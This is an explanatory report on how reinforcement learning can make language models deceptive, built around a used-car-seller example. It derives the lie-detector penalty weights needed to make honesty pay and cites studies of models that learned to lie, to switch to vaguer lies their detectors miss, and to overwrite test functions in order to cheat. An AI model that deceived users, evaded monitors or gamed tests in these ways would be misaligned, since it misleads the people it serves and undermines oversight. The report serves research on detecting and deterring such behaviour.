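# Penalty weight, detection rate and the tradeoff between deception and task reward in reinforcement learning

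## What is the tradeoff between task reward and honesty in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system produces an output, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to write by predicting text. The reward may come from a program that tests an answer, a second model that imitates human judgments, or an event such as a sale.

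Reward and honesty trade off when a false answer scores higher than a true one, because training for higher reward then makes the model less honest. A developer who wants both can run a lie detector over the outputs and subtract a penalty from the reward for each lie it catches. How often the trained model still lies depends on the size of the penalty, the quality of the detector, and training settings that have no obvious connection to honesty.

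The definitions below use one example, a language model acting as a used-car dealer over chat. Its instructions list the facts about each car, including that one has a failing gearbox. A buyer asks whether that car has any mechanical problems. The dealer's reward is 1 if the buyer buys the car and 0 otherwise. The figures in this example are invented, and the calculations that use them are original to this report.

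This case resembles real experiments. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built a used-car environment in which a buyer questions a seller who privately knows a list of material defects. All four reasoning models tested gave both deceptive and honest answers, though no prompt asked for deception. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language-model seller, with its profit at the end of each round of bargaining as the reward.

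### How a sale can reward a lie

A policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which an episode is one prompt and one complete answer, and the answer gets a single reward.

Suppose the car seller has only two answers. It can disclose the gearbox problem and offer a discount, which sells the car 3 times in 10, or it can say that the car has no problems, which sells it 7 times in 10. At the start of training it lies in 10% of conversations, so its average reward is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34.

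One step of policy-gradient training, the family of methods used here, goes as follows. The model samples an answer and the training program records the reward. The program subtracts a baseline, typically an average of recent rewards, and the difference is the answer's advantage. It then computes the gradient, meaning the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that this answer becomes more probable, and moves them by an amount proportional to the advantage:

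change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(answer | prompt)

Here π is the policy. A negative advantage reverses the direction and makes the answer less probable.

A lie that sells the car has an advantage of 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, and so does an honest answer that sells it, so any single training step may favor honesty. Over many steps, training favors lying on average, because lies have a mean advantage of +0.36 and honest answers −0.04. If p is the probability of lying, the average push toward lying is proportional to p(1 − p) × 0.4, where 0.4 is the difference between the sales rates of lies and honest answers. The push is weak when the model almost never lies, because training then has few lies to compare with honest answers, and strongest when the model lies half the time. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a push of the same form for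 a model choosing between two verdicts.

The reward depends on the sale and not on honesty, so the program treats hiding a fault in the gearbox the same way as writing a better description of the seats. Training on outcomes is popular partly because it can find strategies that nobody specified. For example, the seller that Liu and colleagues trained became better at matching buyers with products, although its reward had no term for matching. Training can produce lying in the same way, without anyone specifying it.

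The problem also appears when a program checks the answers. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, a model says whether code is correct. A test can confirm a claimed bug, but no finite set of tests can confirm that code has none. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find nothing, it will also be rewarded for giving that answer about code with bugs that the tests miss.

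El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured the effect in sales pitches. Two models wrote pitches for real product listings, simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the winners. This method is simpler than policy-gradient training, but it also favors outputs that earn more reward. When Llama-3.1-8B was also trained to predict the customers' comments, it won 5.9 percentage points more than an even share of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. For Qwen3-8B, trained on winning pitches alone, that share rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with almost no gain in sales. These rates are small, and another model judged which pitches were misrepresentations. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found in *Used Car Salesbots?* that policy-gradient training on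 profit also made negotiating agents less honest.

### The honesty penalty

Here a deceptive output, or lie, is one that leads its reader to believe something that the context available to the model contradicts, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Studies define deception differently. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, count only responses that the earlier context directly contradicts. Merrill and Srivastava also count concealing or playing down a known defect. If the seller answers the question about mechanical problems with "she drives beautifully", it has deceived the buyer by Merrill and Srivastava's definition but probably not by Cundy and Gleave's.

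The dealer now buys a lie detector. It might be a second language model that reads the conversation, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the seller model's internal activations. Whenever the detector flags a conversation, the training program subtracts a fixed amount:

training reward = task reward − λ × (1 if flagged, 0 if not)

Adding up objectives with fixed weights in this way has the name linear scalarization. Five quantities describe the arrangement.

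| Symbol | Name | Meaning | At the dealership |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Gain from lying | Extra task reward of a lie over the best honest answer to the same prompt | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| λ | Penalty weight | Amount subtracted when an output is flagged | 0.5 |
| q | Detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR) | Share of checked lies that the detector flags | 0.9 |
| f | False-positive rate | Share of checked honest outputs that the detector wrongly flags | 0.1 |
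| c | Coverage | Share of outputs checked at all | 0.5 |

G is how much more task reward the lie earns than the *best* honest answer. If the seller finds a more persuasive way to disclose the gearbox, G shrinks and the same penalty is more likely to outweigh it.

With these figures, the penalty lowers the average reward for a lie by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225, from 0.7 to 0.475. False alarms lower the average reward for an honest answer by 0.025, from 0.3 to 0.275. The penalty halves the advantage of lying, from 0.4 to 0.2, but lying still earns more reward. Lying earns more whenever G is greater than λc(q − f), the expected-penalty condition.

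Many training runs also penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, whether or not the change involves lying. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models multiplied by a coefficient β. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Suppose the car seller's reference model lies in 10% of conversations and training raises this to 50%. The KL divergence is then about 0.51. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.051, which is less than the 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 gained from the extra lies, so the shift increases total reward. At β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.102 and the shift reduces total reward, though a smaller shift toward lying would still increase it.

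A KL penalty therefore protects honesty only if the reference model is honest, because it keeps the trained model just as close to a dishonest reference model. The penalty may also be absent, since Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason have turned it off.

### Two training methods: GRPO and DPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of a group of the model's own answers. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt (64 in the original work), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the car seller writes eight answers, three lies and five disclosures, and that two of the lies and one of the disclosures sell the car. Before any penalty the group's average is 0.375, so each sale has an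 advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The lies' advantages sum to +1.81 and the disclosures' to −1.81, so the update moves the model toward lying. If all eight answers had been honest, the model could not have learned from them that lying sells more cars. Its learning is therefore limited by its exploration, meaning which answers it happens to try. GRPO is also on-policy, meaning that it learns from outputs the model generates during training. If the model happens to try a kind of lie that the detector misses, the next updates will reinforce it.

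*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method known as DPO, which trains a model on a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model, and β again controls how far the model may move. Strictly speaking, DPO is not reinforcement learning, but it has the same objective of reward minus a KL penalty. The labeler sees the lie detector's result when comparing the answers, and is more likely to prefer the disclosure if the detector flags "no problems". Because the model generates no new answers during training, DPO is off-policy. It can teach the seller to lie if the labels favor lies, but it gives the model little chance to try different wordings and learn which ones the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave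 trained models with both methods on the same labeled data, so their study directly tests whether this difference matters.

### Lying, flagged lying and reward

Such a training run produces three numbers that are easy to confuse. The true rate of lying is the share of all outputs that are deceptive. The flagged rate is the share that the detector flags, which excludes missed and unchecked lies but includes false alarms. The optimizer raises the training reward, which combines sales with penalties.

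The dealership example shows how far they can diverge. Suppose we sample 1,000 conversations at two points in training. Between those points, the seller has found a vaguer kind of lie that sells just as many cars and that the detector usually misses.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lies told | 400 | 800 |
| Detection rate on those lies | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Lies flagged, with half of conversations checked | 180 | 80 |
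| Honest answers flagged | 30 | 10 |
| Flagged rate | 21% | 9% |
| Cars sold | 460 | 620 |
| Average training reward | 0.355 | 0.575 |

A dealer watching the last three rows would see fewer flags, more sales and a higher reward. The true rate of lying has doubled.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) separate these things by sorting responses into four classes, based on whether the response is truthful or deceptive and whether the detector flags it. A lie scores 2 if it passes and −1 if it is flagged, while a truthful response scores 1 either way. In the notation above, G is 1 and λ is 3, except that a false alarm carries no penalty, because a flagged response goes to a more careful labeler who recognizes the truth.

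Their results also show that a detection rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. The detector was set to catch 99% of the lies in a prepared dataset, but 34% of the responses from their smallest trained model, with 1 billion parameters, were still undetected lies. For the largest, with 405 billion, the figure was 14%.

Measuring the true rate requires a source of truth other than the detector. Merrill and Srivastava compute it from the simulation's full state, including the list of defects. Cundy and Gleave use a separate language model as judge, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time. That is good enough to tell a mostly honest model from a mostly deceptive one, but differences of a few percentage points between two models deserve some caution.

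### The deception curve

One way to show the tradeoff is to plot task reward against honesty. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies for which neither reward nor honesty can rise without the other falling. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) plots such a frontier for a sales agent that tries to sell a product with known limitations over three rounds of dialogue. Different personality prompts put the agent at different points along the frontier, and sales scores are lower where the agent is more honest.

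A developer choosing a penalty also needs a plot of the deception rate against either the penalty weight or the detection rate. Each point is a separate, completed training run with everything else held fixed. At the left edge, the penalty is zero or the detector catches nothing, and the model lies as much as the task reward and the KL term lead it to. Lying should become rarer toward the right. Cundy and Gleave plot deception against detection rate and divide each result into detected and undetected lies. Bottman and Oblomkov have no penalty to vary, so they plot honesty against the expected reward for an honest attempt divided by the reward for a bluff. Their curve turns sharply near a ratio of 1, where the two rewards are equal. The steepness of the curve matters in practice because a slightly low penalty reduces honesty only a little on a gradual curve but can eliminate nearly all of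 it on a steep one.

The two horizontal axes, λ and q, differ in two ways. A developer can change λ without changing the detector, but raising q with the same detector means lowering the score at which it raises a flag, which also increases the false-positive rate, f. Cundy and Gleave moved their detection rate from about 35% to 99.8% by letting the false-positive rate go from 0 to 25%. The detection rate also can't exceed 1, while λ has no upper limit. At the dealership, with λ at 0.5 and half the conversations checked, even a perfect detector would reduce the reward for a lie by only 0.25 on average, less than the 0.4 the lie gains.

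## How large must a penalty be before lying stops paying?

At that dealership, honesty would earn the seller more than lying only if the penalty weight exceeded 1, twice the dealer's setting. This threshold comes from comparing the average reward of a lie with that of the best honest answer. The derivations and numbers below are original unless a source is named.

### The expected-penalty condition

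Let R be the average task reward of the best honest answer to a prompt. The detector checks and wrongly flags that answer in a share cf of cases, so its average training reward is

R − λcf

A lie earns G more task reward, but the detector flags it in a share cq of cases, so its average training reward is

R + G − λcq

Lying pays when the lie's average is the larger of the two:

R + G − λcq > R − λcf

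R appears on both sides and drops out. Moving the penalty terms to the right leaves

G > λc(q − f)

The right-hand side is the penalty gap, the amount by which penalties cost a lie more than they cost an honest answer. Setting the two sides equal and solving for λ gives the break-even weight:

break-even λ = G / (c(q − f))

For the dealer this is 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 1.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974) models an offender as someone who expects more from the offense than from any alternative. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) includes the chance of acquitting a guilty person, εA, and the chance of convicting an innocent one, εC. In its model, a person breaks the law when the gain exceeds (1 − εA − εC) × the probability of detection × the fine. Substituting q for 1 − εA, f for εC, c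 for the probability of detection and λ for the fine gives the expected-penalty condition. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem with a similar condition for a game between an agent and a monitor.

The same arithmetic applies to a real training experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems, where it could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. This is not quite lying to a reader, but it earns reward in the same way. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. To simulate a monitor with 90% accuracy, the researchers flipped the true label of each output with 10% probability, so q was 0.9 and f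 was 0.1.

They put the expected reward at 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, given that the model solved about 35% of the problems. A penalty weight of 3 reproduces both figures:

cheating: 3.5 − 3 × 0.9 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.25

G is then 1.95 and the penalty gap is 2.4, so honesty has the higher expected reward. Wong and colleagues report that the model's performance after training against these randomly erring monitors was consistent with such expected values. With the same weight and solve rate, cheating would have the higher expected reward if the monitor's accuracy fell below 82.5%.

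### Weight, coverage and false alarms

Suppose G = 0.3, λ = 1, q = 0.8 and f = 0.05. If the developer checks half of the outputs, the penalty gap is 1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is more than G, so honesty earns more reward than lying. If the developer checks only a quarter, the gap falls to 0.1875, and lying earns more until λ reaches 1.6.

| Coverage (c) | Break-even weight (λ) | Share of honest answers that pay it |
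|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.25% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 40 | 0.05% |

The condition depends on weight and coverage only through their product, λc. On average, doubling the weight therefore makes up for halving the coverage, and the break-even weight grows without limit as coverage approaches zero. Honest answers lose an average of 0.02 in every row of the table, but at 1% coverage that average comes from a 40-point loss on one honest answer in 2,000, while the total gain from lying is 0.3.

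A developer with an expensive detector has reason to check rarely and punish heavily. Polinsky and Shavell show that this is the cheapest way to deter offenders who care only about the expected fine, because the state can set the highest possible fine and spend less on detection. Language models may respond differently, since Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected fine.

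Substituting a larger penalty for more checks also requires the checks to be random. If the detector covers only some kinds of task, and the model can tell which, coverage is effectively zero on the rest, and no penalty weight can stop lying from raising expected reward there. Concentrating the checks can still be better when only a few are possible. In the example with λ = 1, lying stops raising expected reward at 40% coverage, so checking a random quarter of all outputs leaves lying advantageous on every task. Using the same number of checks on 60% of the tasks raises coverage there to about 42%, enough to give honesty the higher expected reward on those tasks. Polinsky and Shavell credit this idea to Lando and Shavell, and illustrate it with a tax authority that audits only people whose last names begin with certain letters.

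False alarms penalize honest answers, and they also weaken deterrence, because a model that may be penalized anyway has less to lose by lying. For a given penalty, deterrence depends only on the difference between the detection rate q and the false positive rate f, so raising f by one percentage point weakens it as much as lowering q by one percentage point.

False positives matter when a developer chooses the detector's threshold. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 68% of lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 91% at 1%, and 99.8% at 25%. Their study did not penalize false positives. If it had applied the full penalty to them, the required weight would have depended on the detection rate minus the false-positive rate (q − f), which was about 0.68, 0.90 and 0.75 at the three settings. The 25% setting would then need about 20% more weight than the 1% setting, even though it catches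 more lies.

False alarms can also discourage a model from answering at all. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage even people who would have obeyed the law from taking part in an activity. A model may similarly avoid answering if the detector never flags a vague non-answer. Once λcf exceeds the extra task reward that an honest answer earns over the non-answer, the non-answer becomes the better of the two.

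When the detector flags lies and honest answers at the same rate (q = f), no penalty weight can stop lying from paying. A detector that flags half of all lies and half of all honest answers lowers the expected reward for both by the same amount, however large λ is. If q is less than f, honest answers lose more reward than lies do, and raising λ increases the advantage of lying.

A detector that starts out well can end up in this state during training. In an experiment from *hacktrace* (2026), a model earned one point for writing code that passed the visible tests, minus λ times a monitor's score between 0 and 1. Because this penalty replaces a flat charge per flag, the average scores of cheating and honest solutions take the place of q and f. One monitor judged solutions by their word frequencies. At first it scored a random cheating solution above a random honest one 96% of the time. By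 step 240 the model had largely stopped putting comments in its cheating solutions, and the figure had fallen to 14%. Cheating had returned to 46% of the passing solutions, even though λ was 10, ten times the reward for passing.

### When a flagged lie forfeits its reward

Instead of subtracting a fixed fine, the developer can cancel the reward of any output that the detector flags. Assume that task rewards are never negative. An honest answer keeps R unless the detector wrongly flags it, and a lie keeps R + G unless the detector catches it:

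honest answer: R(1 − cf)

lie: (R + G)(1 − cq)

Lying pays when the lie's average is larger. Collecting the terms in G on one side gives

G > R × c(q − f) / (1 − cq)

This condition has no λ, so the developer has no penalty weight to raise. It now depends on R, because a model whose honest answers earn little has little to forfeit. In the example above at half coverage, an honest reward of 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.3125, just above the gain of 0.3, so honesty earns slightly more than lying. With an honest reward of 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.125 and lying earns much more. Forfeiture is weakest on hard tasks, where honest answers usually fail and a lie is likely to gain the most. It is strongest when the developer checks everything with a very good detector. As cq approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit, because a lie that is certain to be caught earns nothing.

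The developer can also combine the two, so that a flagged output loses its task reward and pays a fine as well. R + λ then replaces R in the forfeiture condition, and the break-even fine becomes

break-even λ = G(1 − cq) / (c(q − f)) − R

At quarter coverage with an honest reward of 0.5, the required penalty is 0.78, about half the 1.6 the developer needs when a flagged lie keeps its task reward.

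Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derives a closely related pair of conditions for supply chains in which companies put down a deposit and lose it if their signed records contradict each other. The model assumes no false positives. If a company gains g by lying and the probability of detection is p, the deposit must exceed g/p when the liar keeps the gain after detection, but only g(1 − p)/p when detection reverses the gain. At p = 0.5, the deposit must be twice as large if the liar keeps the gain. Cochinescu recommends planning for the larger deposit, because a payment may have cleared before anyone finds the contradiction. A developer training a language model can avoid this problem, because the training program can wait for the detector's result before assigning any reward.

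### What the condition assumes

The condition depends on four assumptions: training responds only to average reward, the detection rate stays the same however the model lies, the developer knows G, and training finds the policy with the highest reward.

A risk-neutral optimizer responds only to averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 40 points the same as a certain loss of 0.4. People are often not risk-neutral, and Polinsky and Shavell show that a smaller expected fine is enough to deter someone who dislikes risk. Basic policy-gradient training is close to risk-neutral because the size of each update is proportional to the advantage. But a training run samples a limited number of answers, and GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, which one large penalty can inflate. Whether frequent small penalties work better than rare large ones is therefore an open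 question.

The assumption of a constant detection rate is probably the least realistic of the four. A model can choose among many lies, and the penalty has to outweigh the gain from each one. In the earlier example at half coverage, deterring the lie takes a weight above 0.8. Suppose the model could also tell a vaguer lie that gains only 0.2 but that the detector catches 20% of the time. Deterring the vaguer lie takes a weight of about 2.7. At λ = 1, the penalty deters the original lie but not the vaguer one, so the model does best by switching to the vaguer lie.

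Real detectors tend to deter lying less than the condition predicts. Wong and colleagues found that probes and language-model judges suppressed cheating no better than simulated monitors of equal or lower accuracy, and often worse. The simulated monitors made their mistakes at random, which left the model no pattern to learn. Cundy and Gleave used the same scores as Hollinsworth and colleagues. With those scores, a lie earns 2 − 3q on average and the truth earns 1, so lying should have no advantage once the detector catches a third of lies. But Cundy and Gleave's GRPO-trained models lied in over 85% of responses when the detection rate was below about 75%. Polinsky and Shavell note that heavier sanctions may lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. If models respond similarly to a higher penalty weight λ, the detection rate q falls, and the heavier penalty can fail to stop the lying.

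The gain from lying, G, usually differs from prompt to prompt and isn't known exactly. A penalty weight that offsets the average gain still leaves lying better rewarded than honesty on prompts where the gain is higher. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, people also differ in how much they gain from breaking the law, so a higher expected fine deters more people but not everyone at once. If all prompts offer nearly the same gain, a small change in the penalty could switch the trained model from lying to honesty on almost all of them.

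G also changes during training. The model that Wong and colleagues trained solved about 20% of the standard problems at the start. At that solve rate, an honest attempt earns 1.1 before penalties and G is 2.4. This equals the penalty gap of the 90%-accurate monitor, so the penalty that favors honesty at a 35% solve rate only breaks even at 20%. On an easier set of problems, the starting solve rate was 49%, which lowers G to 1.53. A developer who cannot track these changes may prefer to set a limit on deception and let an algorithm adjust the penalty weight.

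Training does not always settle on the answer that earns the most reward. Wong and colleagues also trained models with no monitor, so cheating carried no penalty. On the easier problems, a cheating solution earned 3.5 and an honest attempt earned about 2 at the start of training, yet in 40% of the runs cheating never became the dominant behavior. Training twice as long on those problems made little difference. A KL penalty can also keep a model from reaching the most rewarding answer, so the break-even weight alone does not determine how often a trained model lies.

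## Why can a small change in the penalty switch a model between lying and honesty?

Take a single question to the used-car seller, and suppose that training finds the policy with the highest average reward. Without a KL penalty, that policy either always lies or never lies. If p is the probability of lying, the average training reward is

average training reward of an honest answer + p × [G − λc(q − f)]

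The bracket is the net gain from lying, or what remains of G after the penalties. The formula is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. The best choice is p = 1 if the net gain is positive, however small, and p = 0 if it is negative. If the net gain is exactly zero, the formula has the same value at every lying rate. As λ increases, the deception rate therefore drops straight from 100% to 0% at the break-even weight, G / (c(q − f)).

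The worked examples below are original calculations. Most of them use G = 1 and c(q − f) = 0.5, so the break-even weight is 2. The best policy always lies at λ = 1.99, where lying yields a net gain of 0.005 per answer, and never lies at λ = 2.01.

This argument applies to more than lying. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximizing expected reward alone puts all of a language model's probability on the highest-scoring text or texts. Better exploration would not prevent this, because the optimum would be the same even if the model sampled every possible text equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes this collapse to the objective itself.

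A related switch appears in experiments with code. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty. They deliberately made the grader unreliable, so that it passed correct solutions at one rate and incorrect solutions at another. Incorrect solutions then earn more reward on average than correct ones exactly when the grader passes them more often. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the test problems. When the grader passed 50% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones, training reduced the solve rate to 0.16%. Equal pass rates left it almost unchanged at 13.4%, and a perfect grader raised it to 20.8%. Each figure is an average over five runs.

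The collapse on one side of the threshold was much sharper than the improvement on the other. One reason is that the runs lasted only 1,410 steps. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, learning speed is proportional to the difference between the two pass rates, so a run close to the threshold takes far longer to reach its final state. A developer who stops training early should therefore expect a gentler curve than the step, even without a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues also suspect that the training software exaggerated the collapse by giving zero reward to answers that ran over the length limit.

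### The optimum with a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the optimum itself. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and R(y) for the answer's average training reward, with the lie penalty already subtracted. On one prompt, training maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. Introduce a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

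R(y) − β(log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + μ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant

and therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Every answer that the reference model might give keeps some probability, so the optimum is no longer all or nothing.

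To get from single answers to a lying rate, assume that all lies to a given prompt earn the same average training reward, and that all honest answers do too. Let p₀ be the reference model's lying rate. The probabilities of the lies then add up to p₀ × exp(reward of a lie/β) / Z, and those of the honest answers to (1 − p₀) × exp(reward of an honest answer/β) / Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z, and taking logarithms gives

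log-odds of lying = reference log-odds + [G − λc(q − f)] / β

The log-odds of lying are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the lying rate. They are 0 at a lying rate of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%.

The reduction is exact because answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*). Training moves probability from one class to the other without changing the proportions within each class. If some lies earn more reward than others, the formula still holds with an adjusted reward for the class, which is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's lies. This adjusted reward falls between the average lie's reward and the best lie's reward. It approaches the best lie's reward as β shrinks, so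 the highest-reward lie determines the threshold when the KL penalty is weak.

### Where the curve drops, and how steeply

Suppose the reference model lies in 5% of its answers, a log-odds of −2.94. The table gives the penalty weight at which the optimal policy has each lying rate.

| KL coefficient (β) | 90% lying | 50% lying | 10% lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.41 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
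| No KL penalty | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At β = 0.1, the deception rate falls gradually along an S-shaped curve as λ rises, so setting λ a little too low makes the model lie only somewhat more. At β = 0.01, almost the whole drop happens close to λ = 1.94. Raising λ by about 5%, from 1.90 to 1.99, cuts the deception rate from 89% to 8%.

A small change in the detector can also switch the model between lying and honesty. With β = 0.01, every output checked and λ fixed at 2, lying falls from 90% to 10% as q − f rises from 0.474 to 0.496. This change of about two percentage points in the detection rate could easily be smaller than the error in measuring it.

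Two formulas describe the curve. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the weight at which the model lies half the time:

midpoint λ = (G + β × reference log-odds) / (c(q − f))

The distance between the 90% and 10% points is

width = 4.39 × β / (c(q − f))

where 4.39 is the difference between the log-odds of 90% and 10%. The width doesn't depend on G, so a task with a larger gain from lying has a drop that is just as narrow, but at a higher weight. Poor coverage or a weak detector stretches the curve as well as moving it to the right.

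In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for any reward minus λ times a cost. At the KL-regularized optimum, the average cost never rises as λ rises, and it falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β. For the two classes here, the deception rate falls by p(1 − p) × c(q − f) / β per unit of λ. The drop is fastest when the model lies half the time. From there, an extra 0.1 of penalty weight lowers the deception rate by 12 percentage points if β is 0.1, and an extra 0.01 does the same if β is 0.01. The proof applies to rewards and costs that are fixed functions of the answer, so it does not cover a detector that gets worse during training.

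At the break-even weight the net gain is zero, and the optimal policy lies exactly as often as the reference model, whatever β is. In the example, every curve with a KL penalty passes through 5% at λ = 2. Rad and colleagues find the same for unreliable graders. With any KL penalty, a grader that passes correct and incorrect solutions equally often leaves the share of incorrect solutions at the reference model's level, and a better grader lowers it.

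When the KL penalty is very strong, changing the lie penalty has little effect on how often the model lies. At β = 1, the model in the example lies in 12.5% of answers with no lie penalty and in 5% at λ = 2. The strong KL penalty also reduces task reward, because it limits improvements to honest answers.

Whether a given β is weak depends on the scale of the reward, which GRPO changes by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The formula then divides the net gain by β times that standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.05 and the curve is half as wide.

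Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where GRPO settles when each answer earns either 0 or 1. In an idealized version that solves each round exactly and ignores clipping, the log-odds of success rise above the reference model's by approximately 1 / (β√(s(1 − s))), where s is the final success rate. This increase is always at least 2/β. The same arithmetic applies to any two fixed rewards, however close together, so if sales and flags involved no chance, GRPO would turn the S-curve back into something very close to a step at the break-even weight. Real sales and flags do involve chance, which increases the standard deviation and makes the curve less steep than that.

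### Mixed gains smooth the curve

The break-even weight differs between prompts because the gain from lying does. In the earlier case without a KL penalty, if c(q − f) stays at 0.5 and G is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, each prompt still has its own step, but the steps are spread between λ = 1 and λ = 3. The overall deception rate is the share of prompts whose gain still exceeds the penalty gap, so it falls linearly from 100% at λ = 1 to 0% at λ = 3.

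With a KL penalty, the overall curve is the average of many S-curves. At β = 0.1 and a reference lying rate of 5%, the same spread of gains lowers the 90% point from 0.97 to 0.52 and raises the 10% point from 1.85 to 2.30. The midpoint stays at 1.41, but the drop becomes about twice as wide.

The deception rate across the whole training set can therefore change gradually even when the model's behavior on single prompts changes abruptly. An overall rate of 50% might come from a model that lies half the time on every prompt, or from one that always lies on half the prompts and never on the others. A developer can tell these apart before adjusting λ by sampling several answers to each prompt. In the second case, raising λ slightly has no effect on most prompts but switches the model from always lying to never lying on a few.

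This smoothing happens only if the model can tell high-gain prompts from low-gain ones. Otherwise, it has to lie at the same rate on all of them, so only the average gain matters. Without a KL penalty, the deception rate would then drop in one step at λ = 2, even though the gains vary. A model that shares its parameters across all prompts probably falls between these two cases.

### Honest and deceptive reference models

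The reference model's lying rate moves the midpoint of the curve without changing its width. A reference model that is usually honest has negative log-odds of lying, so lying becomes rare at a lower penalty weight than the expected-penalty condition implies. If the reference model usually lies, lying becomes rare only at a higher weight.

| Reference lying rate | Midpoint at β = 0.1 | Midpoint at β = 0.01 |
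|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.62 | 1.86 |
| 5% | 1.41 | 1.94 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 2.59 | 2.06 |

If the reference model lies 95% of the time, the trained model also lies 95% of the time when the penalty weight λ is set to its break-even value of 2. At β = 0.1, reducing lying to 5% requires a weight of about 3.2. At β = 0.01, the choice of reference model hardly changes the weight at which the trained model lies half the time.

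Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for this effect in their trained models. They adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target of 0.15. They then grouped their experiments into fourteen sets and ran a regression in each, predicting the final model's rate of undetected lies from how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies to honest answers and how often the reference model already told such lies. Both predictors had positive coefficients in all fourteen sets. In twelve, the researchers could not distinguish the sizes of the two effects. In the other two, the reward model's preference had the larger effect, and the reference model's effect was indistinguishable from zero.

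The regressions are correlational, and the two causes are hard to separate completely. Hollinsworth and colleagues made their reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which include many of the lies that the detector missed. A weak detector can therefore make the reference model less honest as well as making the reward favor lies. Still, the result helps explain why their larger models ended up lying less. The larger reward models favored undetected lies more strongly at low detection rates, but the larger reference models were more honest to begin with.

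### Does a KL penalty protect honesty in practice?

In theory, a KL penalty most strongly discourages the kinds of lie that the reference model almost never tells. How much it helps depends on the penalty's weight, β, and the values developers use can be small compared with the reward. The next section gives the measured effect of β in training with a lie detector. Experiments on cheating in code offer separate evidence, including on whether a model's stated reasoning matches its actions.

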